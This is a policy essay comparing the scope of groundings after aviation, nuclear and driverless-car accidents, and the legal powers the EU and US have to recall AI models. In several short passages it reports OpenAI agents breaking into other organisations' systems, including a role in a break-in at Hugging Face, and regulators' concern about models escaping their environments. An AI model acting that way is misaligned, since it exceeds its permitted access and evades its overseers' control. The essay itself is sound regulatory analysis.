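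Airworthiness certificates had little to do with the crashes. Before issuing one, an inspector checks that the jet matches its approved design, and every MAX with the dangerous version of MCAS did. Withholding the certificates gave the FAA leverage over Boeing and a closer look at its factories, but it could not have exposed a mistake in the design.

The FAA's certification of each new MAX also did not reliably catch factory mistakes. The Alaska Airlines jet that lost a panel in January 2024 was almost new, and had left the factory without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA had been issuing the certificates for every new MAX since 2019, so it must have certified that jet.

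### Whether the reform worked

Nobody can yet judge the Act by its results. The FAA approves only a few new airliners a decade, and design errors as deadly as MCAS are rare even among those, so a long period without another would be weak evidence that the Act had prevented one.

Of the new rules, the check on human-factors assumptions looks more likely to have caught MCAS than the disclosure rule. The disclosure rule would have required Boeing to describe the system in full, but it depends on the manufacturer's honesty, and Boeing's technical pilots deceived the FAA even though doing so was already a crime. Boeing's milder hazard rating for MCAS assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly, and that rating allowed the system to rely on one sensor. Under the new rules, FAA engineers would have had to examine that assumption before delegating any certification work, though they might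 still have accepted it.

Boeing now seems to test such assumptions more seriously than it did for MCAS, when its simulator tests left out the faulty sensor. In simulator trials for the 777-9, the first version of the 777X, more than 200 airline pilots faced malfunctions they had not been told to expect, according to Boeing's *Airline pilots advance 777-9 human factors testing* (2026).

The Act has done less for manufacturing, which was not its main subject. After the panel blew out, the FAA capped MAX production, and it later sought to fine Boeing $3.1 million for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Boeing took in that much revenue about every 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2025. The FAA's power to withhold approval is a much greater threat to the company. Boeing could not raise production from 38 jets a month to 42 until the FAA agreed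 in October 2025. In November 2026 it still had to pass an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from its new 737 production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

The Act applies to any company that wants American approval for an airliner, so it covers far more than the grounding order did. In practice, Boeing has had most of the delays. Airbus, which was working mainly with European regulators and had no recent crashes to explain, got the A321XLR into service in November 2024, about a year later than planned.

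Halting one aircraft slowed the approval of later ones, including the 777X, which did not share the fault. This could happen because every new airliner already needed the FAA's approval before an airline could carry passengers in it. Congress only had to make that approval harder to get, and Boeing could still design, build and test all three aircraft while it waited.

The stricter approach may not last. The troubles of the 777X and the two MAX versions have prompted the FAA to propose streamlining its certification standards, FLYING reported. Some of that may be overdue, since a slow process is not necessarily careful. But faster certification can also mean less scrutiny, as it did when the FAA saved time by accepting Boeing's word about MCAS.

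## Why some disasters halt one product and others a whole technology

Other aircraft kept flying while the 737 MAX was grounded, but some disasters have halted a whole technology. The German airship *Hindenburg* burned in May 1937, and no company has run a transatlantic passenger service by airship since. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, every reactor in the country shut down, including dozens the tsunami had not damaged.

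Death tolls do not explain the difference. The *Hindenburg* fire killed 36 people. A McDonnell Douglas DC-10 crash in Chicago in 1979 killed 273, yet airlines were flying the model again seven weeks later.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | What carried on | What ended the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | Two jets broke up in the air, killing 56 | All Comets | Four and a half years for airline passengers | Propeller aircraft, and work on rival jets | A redesigned version, the Comet 4 |
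| DC-10, 1979 | An engine came off at take-off | All DC-10s in the US | 37 days | Other airliners | Inspections and new maintenance rules |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Two battery failures, no deaths | All 50 in service | About three months | Other airliners | A box that contains a battery fire |
| MAX 9, 2024 | A panel blew out, no deaths | 171 jets with the same kind of panel | Almost three weeks | Other MAX jets | An inspection of each jet |
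| Concorde, 2000 | A burst tyre led to a fuel fire, killing 113 | All 12 remaining Concordes | About 15 months | Slower airliners | Tank linings and stronger tyres |
| Passenger airships, 1937 | The *Hindenburg* fire | Long-distance passenger service | For good | Ocean liners, aeroplanes and naval airships | Nothing |
| Japan's reactors, 2011 | Three reactors melted down after a tsunami | Every reactor in Japan | Years, and for good at many plants | Reactors in most other countries | A new regulator and new standards, plant by plant |

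### Drawing the line around an aircraft

After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded only the MAX 9s with that part. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening for an extra emergency exit, which only airlines that fit many seats need. The grounding covered 171 jets, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). These were most of the MAX 9s, Fortune (2024) reported, but MAX 9s with a working door instead of a plug could keep flying.

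The FAA expected inspecting each jet to take only four to eight hours. Most of the delay came from deciding what to inspect. Boeing had to revise its first instructions, and the FAA then wanted data from 40 trial inspections before it approved a procedure on 24 January. FAA (2024) explained that a jet that passed would match its original design, which was safe. Nobody had to redesign anything, because the mistake was in the assembly. The FAA's limit on production covered every version of the MAX because the same factory assembled them all.

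The FAA grounded more DC-10s than it turned out to need to. It suspended the type certificate because of cracked engine mountings, but a maintenance shortcut, not the design, had caused the cracks, as Cranky Flier points out. Some airlines had been removing the engine and its mounting in one piece, which could crack the mounting. The FAA also grounded the DC-10s of airlines that removed the two separately and had not caused this damage.

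Regulators let the Boeing 787 return to service without a full explanation of its battery failures. Investigators traced the failures to short circuits inside a battery cell but never settled what caused the short circuits. Boeing added insulation between the cells and a steel box that vents smoke out of the aircraft, so that a burning battery could not endanger the flight. When a cell failed on another 787 in Tokyo in January 2014, the damage stayed inside the box. Airbus, meanwhile, went back to an older type of battery for its new A350, although no regulator had told it to.

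The Comet returned to service too early because engineers guessed at the cause of a crash. The British airline BOAC stopped flying the aircraft after one broke up near the island of Elba on 10 January 1954. Engineers then made dozens of changes to cover every cause they could imagine, and passenger flights resumed on 23 March. Another Comet broke up near Naples 16 days later. This time Britain withdrew the aircraft's certificate, and engineers put a whole fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until it burst from metal fatigue.

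### When one model is the whole technology

The Comet was the only jet airliner in passenger service in 1954, so grounding it stopped all passenger jet travel until September 1956, when the Soviet airline Aeroflot introduced the Tupolev Tu-104. The technology survived because other manufacturers kept working on it. In July 1954, three months after the second crash, Boeing flew the prototype that led to its 707.

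Concorde was likewise the only supersonic airliner in service when an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000. Air France stopped flying the aircraft at once, while British Airways carried on for three weeks, until regulators were about to suspend the aircraft's certificate. Engineers worked out what caused the crash and developed a fix they could test. Concorde carried passengers again from November 2001, but demand was weak and maintenance was becoming more expensive, so both airlines retired it in 2003. Because nobody was close to offering a successor, supersonic passenger travel ended when Concorde retired.

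In both cases, regulators stopped the use of a whole technology by grounding a single model. Jet travel came back because several companies were developing jets and airlines wanted them. Concorde's makers repaired their aircraft successfully, but that could not make up for the lack of customers and other supersonic airliners.

### Airships and nuclear reactors

No government banned passenger airships after the *Hindenburg* fire. The Zeppelin company retired its other passenger airship within weeks and stopped carrying passengers on hydrogen. The obvious fix was to use helium, which does not burn, but the United States controlled nearly all the world's supply. Congress allowed exports for commercial airships in 1937. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the US interior secretary, Harold Ickes, refused to release the gas because Germany might use it for war.

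Aeroplanes were also catching up with airships. Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat in June 1939. The fire ended passenger airship travel sooner, but airships would probably have lost most of their customers to aeroplanes anyway.

An earlier airship disaster stopped the technology in only one country. The British government's R101 crashed in France in October 1930, killing 48 people. Britain then gave up on passenger airships and scrapped the R100, a privately built airship of a different design that had flown to Canada and back that summer. Germany carried on and put the *Hindenburg* into service in 1936.

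Japan's reactors stopped gradually, mostly without being ordered to. A Japanese reactor had to shut down for inspection about every 13 months. After Fukushima, the government demanded new safety checks before a reactor could restart, and local leaders withheld their agreement. Reactors went offline one after another until the last stopped in May 2012, 14 months after the accident. Two restarted that July and ran for about a year. None ran between September 2013 and August 2015, and by the end of 2025 only 14 of the original 54 had restarted.

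After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the worst nuclear accident in history, the Soviet Union modified its other reactors of the same design and kept using them. It even restarted the three undamaged reactors at Chernobyl, the last of which ran until 2000. Italy, more than a thousand kilometres away, closed all its reactors after a referendum in 1987. Both countries were reacting to the same accident, so something else must account for much of the difference.

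### Driverless cars: Uber and Cruise

Driverless cars are the closest of these cases to AI models, because they rely on software that has learned from data. Unlike an aircraft maker, an American carmaker certifies its own vehicles and does not need federal approval of a design. If it finds a safety defect, it must declare a recall, which requires it to repair the cars but not necessarily to take them off the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls, but states decide who may run driverless cars on their roads. California does this by issuing permits to companies.

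| Case | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | What carried on | What ended the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | A test car killed a pedestrian | Uber's road tests | Nine months, and for good in Arizona | Most rivals' tests | Revised software and tighter supervision |
| Cruise, 2023 | A car dragged an injured pedestrian | Cruise's driverless cars | For good | Waymo, and Cruise's tests with a driver | Nothing |
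| Waymo, 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Driverless freeway rides | Since November 2026 | Rides on city streets | Not yet over |

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she was about to cross the car's path, according to the full NTSB report.

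The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second because Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. Like Boeing with MCAS, Uber relied on a person to step in when the software failed, but the operator was looking down towards a phone.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Toyota also paused some of its tests, but Ford, Nissan, General Motors and Waymo carried on, according to Automotive Fleet's *Arizona Halts Uber's Autonomous Testing* (2018). The Drive's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash* reported that the chipmaker Nvidia, one of Uber's suppliers, suspended its own tests until it knew more. The companies that carried on did not wait to find out how Uber's software had failed, because the car was Uber's.

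Some suppliers tried to keep the blame on Uber. Aptiv, which had made the Volvo's standard radar and camera, pointed out that Uber had switched its system off. Mobileye, which makes chips and sensors for avoiding collisions, ran its own software on a video of the crash and announced that the software had detected Herzberg about a second before impact. Its chief executive argued that newcomers lacked the experience to ensure safety. But Mobileye also called for a formal way of validating safety across the industry, not only at Uber.

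Fortune (2018) reported that Uber had decided not to return to Arizona whatever investigators found. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December. It told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). Engineers could test the repair against the accident itself by running the recorded sensor data through the new software. Passing that test did not show that the software would handle other unusual situations.

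In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

The DMV acted partly because it no longer trusted Cruise. In its suspension order, the DMV wrote that Cruise had shown officials a video that ended at the taxi's first stop, and that they learned about the dragging from another agency (California DMV, 2023). Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the full video (Axios, *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco*, 2023). The suspension had no set end but let Cruise keep testing with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*,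 2023).

In its order, the DMV suspended both the commercial permit the taxi had been operating under and Cruise's permit for driverless testing, because the test cars might behave in the same way. It did not apply this reasoning to Waymo, which ran a similar service on the same streets.

San Francisco wanted the state to go further than suspending Cruise. City Attorney David Chiu repeated a call for another state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, to reverse its decision to let driverless taxis expand without limit (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The commission instead let Waymo expand into more of California in March 2024. Cruise never brought back its driverless taxis, and General Motors stopped funding them that December.

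### Waymo's freeway ban

California stopped only one use of Waymo's cars, driving on freeways. Waymo had begun taking passengers on the state's freeways in November 2025. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company paused these rides in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began bringing them back in late July. Waymo's June recall report described more than a dozen such incidents, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

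The repair did not fix the problem: *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. One of its cars also tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

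Waymo kept offering more than half a million rides a week on city streets and testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Before its driverless cars can return to California freeways, Waymo must give the DMV enough evidence that they can detect and respond safely to hazards such as construction zones and emergency vehicles (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*).

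Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, and Waymo's overall record was good. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, the company reported 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. An independent study covering about 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

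These figures did not address the DMV's concern about workers in closed lanes. Most of the miles were presumably on city streets, and an average can hide a serious weakness in one situation. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo also keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles driven by earlier versions are weaker evidence about the current one. An airliner's safety record is more informative because the design changes slowly.

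Waymo filed two federal recalls on 19 November, and Rivers reported that each appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. A software fault can affect all of them at once, as a flaw in an aircraft's type design can, but Waymo can also repair them all with one update. One recall concerned how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic, and Waymo had finished updating them before it filed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no remedy for that yet, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime.

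Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. It updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA opened an inquiry but let the cars keep operating.

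Unlike Boeing's engineers with MCAS, Waymo's cannot reproduce the whole problem in a simulator, because a car might meet any arrangement of cones, signs, workers and police. They can check that an update handles the incidents they know about, but the next road closure may look different.

### What makes a halt narrow or wide

Whether a disaster halts one product or a whole technology seems to depend on whether people think other products might have the same fault. If investigators can trace the disaster to something only one product has, regulators can leave the others alone. Uber's rivals, though, kept testing before anyone had explained the crash. Knowing the cause isn't always enough to prevent a wider halt, either. In Japan, engineers soon knew that the tsunami had flooded the Fukushima plant's backup power, but all the country's reactors stopped anyway. Every Japanese nuclear plant is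 on the coast, and the same regulator had judged whether each was ready for an earthquake and a tsunami.

The law also has to let officials act on something narrower than the whole technology, such as a type certificate or a company's permit. California could stop Waymo only on freeways because it could add a restriction to the company's permit. Japan licensed its reactors individually, yet all of them ended up shut down, because each had to stop regularly and then needed agreement to restart. An airliner, by contrast, normally keeps its approval until a regulator intervenes. A technology whose products need repeated permission can therefore come to a halt without anyone deciding to halt it.

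Substitutes make a halt easier. Airlines could ground the MAX and still fly older 737s, whereas ocean liners made it easier to do without airships altogether. But a wide halt can happen even when the substitutes are expensive. Japan kept most of its nuclear reactors closed for years, although it had to import large amounts of extra gas and oil, which helped push it into its first annual trade deficit in three decades.

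A repair that engineers can test affects how long a halt lasts more than how much of a technology it covers. The MAX 9s were back within weeks because a mechanic could check the bolts. Waymo's repairs have failed, but the halt has stayed narrow. Airships fit this less well, because engineers knew helium would have dealt with the fire risk. But whoever controls what a repair requires can keep a product out of use for reasons unrelated to safety.

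When people distrust a regulator, their doubts about one product can spread to everything the regulator has approved. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and parliament replaced it in 2012. Many people also lost confidence in the FAA after the MAX crashes, yet no country grounded Boeing's other airliners. Those airliners had flown safely for years, so passengers did not have to rely on the FAA's judgment. Trust in the regulator probably matters more for a new technology, which has no long safety record.

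Companies that depend on a technology usually resist a wide halt, and they often have more money and better access to officials than its opponents. But whether opponents can block a restart may matter more than how much the industry can lobby. Japan's power companies had both the money and the access, yet they could not restart their reactors quickly, because local leaders could refuse and courts sometimes ordered running reactors to stop. Soviet citizens had no comparable way to block the restart at Chernobyl.

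### What so few cases cannot settle

All these cases involve a halt, so we can't tell from them how often disasters lead to one, and anyone who looked only at famous groundings would overestimate how readily regulators act. A DC-10 crashed near Paris in March 1974 after a cargo door came open in flight, killing 346 people, as many as the two MAX crashes. The FAA ordered changes to the door but did not ground the aircraft. Rudder faults brought down two older 737s in 1991 and 1994, killing 157 people, and the FAA had airlines modify the rudder while the aircraft kept flying.

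There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the six conditions. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and at least 53 of these have no example among the 11 main cases, including the MAX. Only airships and Japan's reactors were clearly halted as whole technologies, and they have little in common. One could easily invent a seventh condition that fits all 11 cases equally well.

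The cases are not independent either. The FAA ordered four of the groundings, and its officials learned from one to the next. The agency took three days to ground the MAX in 2019 but one day to ground the MAX 9s in 2024, when nobody had died. A different regulator with the same evidence might have made different choices about which aircraft to ground.

Hindsight also makes the line between one product's fault and a whole technology's look more natural than it was. Other airliners besides the Comet had pressurised cabins in 1954, and engineers did not yet understand metal fatigue in them well. If Britain had grounded all of them until it had tested each type in a water tank, fatigue would now seem less like the Comet's own problem and more like a fault shared by a whole technology, as hydrogen was for airships.

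## Which laws can take an AI model off the market

The European Union has a legal procedure for taking an AI model off the market. The United States has none, but in June 2026 its government used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to suspend two of Anthropic's models. Neither body of law clearly lets officials stop a company from training its next model.

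| Law | Supply to new customers | Use by existing customers | Internal use | Training the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Can stop it in the EU | Can stop it in the EU | Disputed | Probably cannot stop it |
| US export controls | Can stop it for foreigners | Can stop it for foreigners | Might bar foreign staff | Cannot stop it directly |
| US vehicle safety law | Can stop sales of defective cars | Can require a free repair | Does not apply | Does not apply |
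| California's SB 53 | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it | Requires risk management | Cannot stop it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it |

### How the EU can recall a model

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Companies that develop the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including the risk of losing control of a model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office and has had formal powers to do so since 2 August 2026. The procedure runs through four articles of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*:

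1. **Request for information.** The Commission asks the developer for documents or anything else it needs to check compliance. It must give its reasons and a deadline.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the source code.
3. **Structured dialogue.** The AI Office may negotiate before requesting any measures. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
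4. **Request for measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to meet certain obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. **Fine.** A developer that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It does not attach that condition to a recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this means the Commission could request a recall straight after an incident, with less evidence than it needs to request a smaller change, though a court might well expect more evidence.

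Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes back or disables what customers already have. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows that the Act defines both terms for AI systems, the finished products built around models. Article 93, however, applies them to models. For a model that customers use over the internet, a recall would presumably mean cutting off everyone in the EU, while customers elsewhere could keep using it.

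Article 93 is weaker than the FAA's emergency order, which made flying the MAX illegal at once. If a developer refuses to comply, the Commission can only fine it, and only after sending preliminary findings and hearing the developer's side. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. But the percentage applies to the previous year's turnover, so the fine would be a smaller share of current revenue for a company whose revenue is growing several-fold a year.

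The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that formal proceedings would be slow. It opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. Christoph also described the unit that oversees the most advanced AI models as small and cited a recommendation to expand it to at least 160 people by 2030.

The European Commission describes informal talks with developers as its "first tool of choice", so it would probably try to get a model withdrawn by agreement first. Developers sell many other products in Europe, which gives them reason to cooperate. The threat of a recall may therefore achieve more than using the formal power to order one.

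### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a journalist who asked what the Commission could do after reports that AI agents from OpenAI had got into other organisations' systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents, but still thought a recall unlikely.

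By mid-October the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December, four months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

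According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, developers generally have extra time, until August 2027, to bring models they put on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

### Whether the EU can reach training and internal use

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, therefore thinks the Act does not cover a model that escapes during testing. But according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a Commission official said the Commission can act once a model has escaped and affected the EU market, although it will not police the testing itself.

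The Commission also told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties begin with a model's large pre-training run, the first stage of training. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But a duty to manage risks during training does not let the Commission forbid training. Article 93 lets it restrict, withdraw or recall "the model", and it would have to read those words very broadly to cover a model that does not exist yet.

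It is less clear whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls this an open question and sets out the arguments on both sides. The best argument for including them is that a model usually needs tools, computing power and access to the company's code to be useful for research, and these make it part of an AI system. The Act treats a developer's model as being on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. That rule contains no explicit requirement that the users be outside the company.

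An explanatory passage in the Act exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes systems that companies build and use solely for scientific research. Pistillo read this exception narrowly, as not covering research meant to produce a commercial product, but acknowledged that the line is blurry. For example, a company that discovers a better way of training models might publish it as science and also use it in its next product.

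Geography limits the EU's reach even on the broad reading. An American company that used a model only in California, and kept the model and its output away from European staff, would have little connection to the EU. The Commission could perhaps threaten action against the company's other products, but that would be hard to call a recall of the internal model.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that a research model it used only internally had played the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That model could have kept running even if the Commission had ordered OpenAI's public models off the European market.

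### The power the US used in June 2026

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require a licence to export controlled items, and refuse to grant one. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a general rule, so it can act against one model within days.

Under the same law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident or refugee. A company that had to keep a model from foreigners would need to know every user's nationality. If it didn't, it might have to switch the model off for everyone, so an export restriction could work as a domestic ban. The restriction might also keep some of the company's own researchers from using the model, because many AI researchers are foreign citizens.

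But export controls were not written to take AI models off the market. The Commerce Department had long advised that letting foreign customers use software over the internet did not by itself export the software. In January 2025 it issued a rule controlling exports of the most advanced models' **weights**, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, but it dropped the rule that May. So it is disputable whether the law covers a model that customers reach only through a website, since they receive its answers but never its weights.

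Export controls also differ from a grounding in their purpose, which is to serve national security and foreign policy. Unlike the FAA, the Commerce Department does not have to find a product unsafe before restricting it, or say what repair would satisfy it. Congress also exempted its decisions from most of the usual court review. The department can therefore act quickly, but a developer may not know how to get the restriction lifted, and the public may not learn whether the model was dangerous.

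### Recalls of cars, medical devices and data

The US government has clearer powers over some products that contain AI. NHTSA, the road safety agency, can order a carmaker to recall a defective vehicle, and dealers may not sell new vehicles with the defect until it is fixed. The Food and Drug Administration can order a recall of medical devices, including software, that are likely to cause death or serious harm.

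Both agencies could force a company to fix or remove an AI model that drives a car or reads medical scans. But their legal authority depends on what a product is for, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose, so neither agency could recall one for helping someone attack a power grid.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, comes closest to having a general power to take AI models off the market. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. In a 2021 settlement, it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models trained on pictures from users it had misled. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The FTC can therefore have a model deleted, but those cases concerned misused data and false accusations of shoplifting. It would have to persuade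 a court that releasing a dangerous general-purpose model was also an unfair practice. On 14 October 2026 it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to reporting by Axios that Bot Mutiny summarised.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Pistillo pointed out that these developers must also manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which makes SB 53 clearer than the EU's Act on this point.

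California's SB 53 does not let anyone order a model off the market. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a trivial sum for companies of this size. But violations include a company's failure to follow its own published plan. If the plan promises to stop using a model that crosses some danger threshold, California can penalise the company for continuing to use it. Because the company writes the plan, it also decides how much the state can enforce.

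A stronger California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, including its training and any modified versions they controlled. The requirement would not have covered copies outside their control.

New York's RAISE Act was also stronger at first. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version dropped the prohibition. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties resemble California's, but companies will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

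President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not itself overturn them, which would take an Act of Congress or a court ruling. A federal override of these two laws would remove useful sources of information about accidents, but it would not remove any power to halt a model, because the states never gave themselves that power.

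### What counts as one model

The FAA could say exactly which jets it was grounding because each had been built to an approved design and had its own registration. An AI model is in one respect easier to identify, because its weights are a file and anyone can check whether two copies are identical. But changing a single number among billions makes a different file, even if the model behaves exactly as before, so an order against one exact file would be easy to evade.

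Developers change models often, and sometimes sell several versions built from the same base model. They may train one version to write code and another to refuse dangerous requests. A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and the filters around it. If a developer changes the filters after an accident, a regulator has to decide whether the result is a repaired product or the same dangerous model.

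Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run counts as the same model. An order against that model could therefore reach all its versions, much as the FAA grounded both the MAX 8 and the MAX 9. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes responsible for a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

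This definition fails when a fault comes from the training method or data rather than a particular run, because the developer could repeat the mistake in a new run that the old order would not cover. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that companies can respond to a restriction by announcing that they have shut down one model and now use a different one. Developers can also train a new model on an old one's answers, which may pass on some of its behaviour without copying any weights.

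Published weights are a more basic obstacle. Some developers let anyone download a model and run it on their own computers. The developer can stop offering the file, and websites can remove it, but nobody can disable the copies people have already saved. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Somebody posted them online within about a week, and Meta sent takedown requests but could not recover the copies.

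A government could make it illegal to run such a model. Large cloud companies would probably obey, which would stop much of the commercial use, but people running copies privately would be hard to find. US export law is little help either, because it generally does not control published technology.

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers could disable it everywhere within minutes, much faster than airlines parked the MAX. Any cloud companies that host copies under contract would have to disable theirs too, but the developer knows who they are. The same legal power could end all use of one frontier model and hardly affect another, depending on whether the developers had published the weights before any accident. A regulator that wanted to keep the option of a recall would have to intervene before anyone published them.

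### Proposals for approval, licensing and audits

Aviation-style approval would let a regulator take an AI model off the market. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes this kind of approval for the largest AI projects, based on the way the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration work. A developer would need permission before a large training run and again before releasing the trained model, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model after release.

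The first of these permissions goes further than aviation rules do, since Boeing could build and test the 777X without a type certificate. Under Salvador's scheme, a regulator could stop frontier development after a disaster by approving no more training runs. Japan's reactors stopped in a similar way, because each needed permission to restart.

The MAX shows that such approval can fail. The FAA had decades of experience, detailed rules and a well-understood product, and it still approved MCAS. An AI regulator would start with much less. Salvador acknowledges that it would be hard to specify what makes a model safe enough to release and to design experiments that reliably show it. Until those problems are solved, approval might give the public more confidence than the tests justify, though the power to refuse it would still be useful.

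In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed relying less on the government's own expertise. Governments would set the results they want and license private companies as regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government could revoke the licence of any regulator that fell short.

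Unlike the Boeing employees who did the checking under the FAA's delegation, a private regulator would be a separate business with a licence to lose. But it would still depend on fees from the companies it regulated, and they could look for a lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring results, which works for frequent, minor accidents but works badly for rare disasters. A private regulator that had approved the MAX would have had a perfect record for the aircraft's first 17 months in service. Revoking its licence after the crashes could also have disrupted every other manufacturer it oversaw, so that one company's accident led to a wider halt.

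*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, focuses on getting reliable information. They want outside auditors to use confidential material to check developers' safety and security claims. They define four levels of assurance, from a limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

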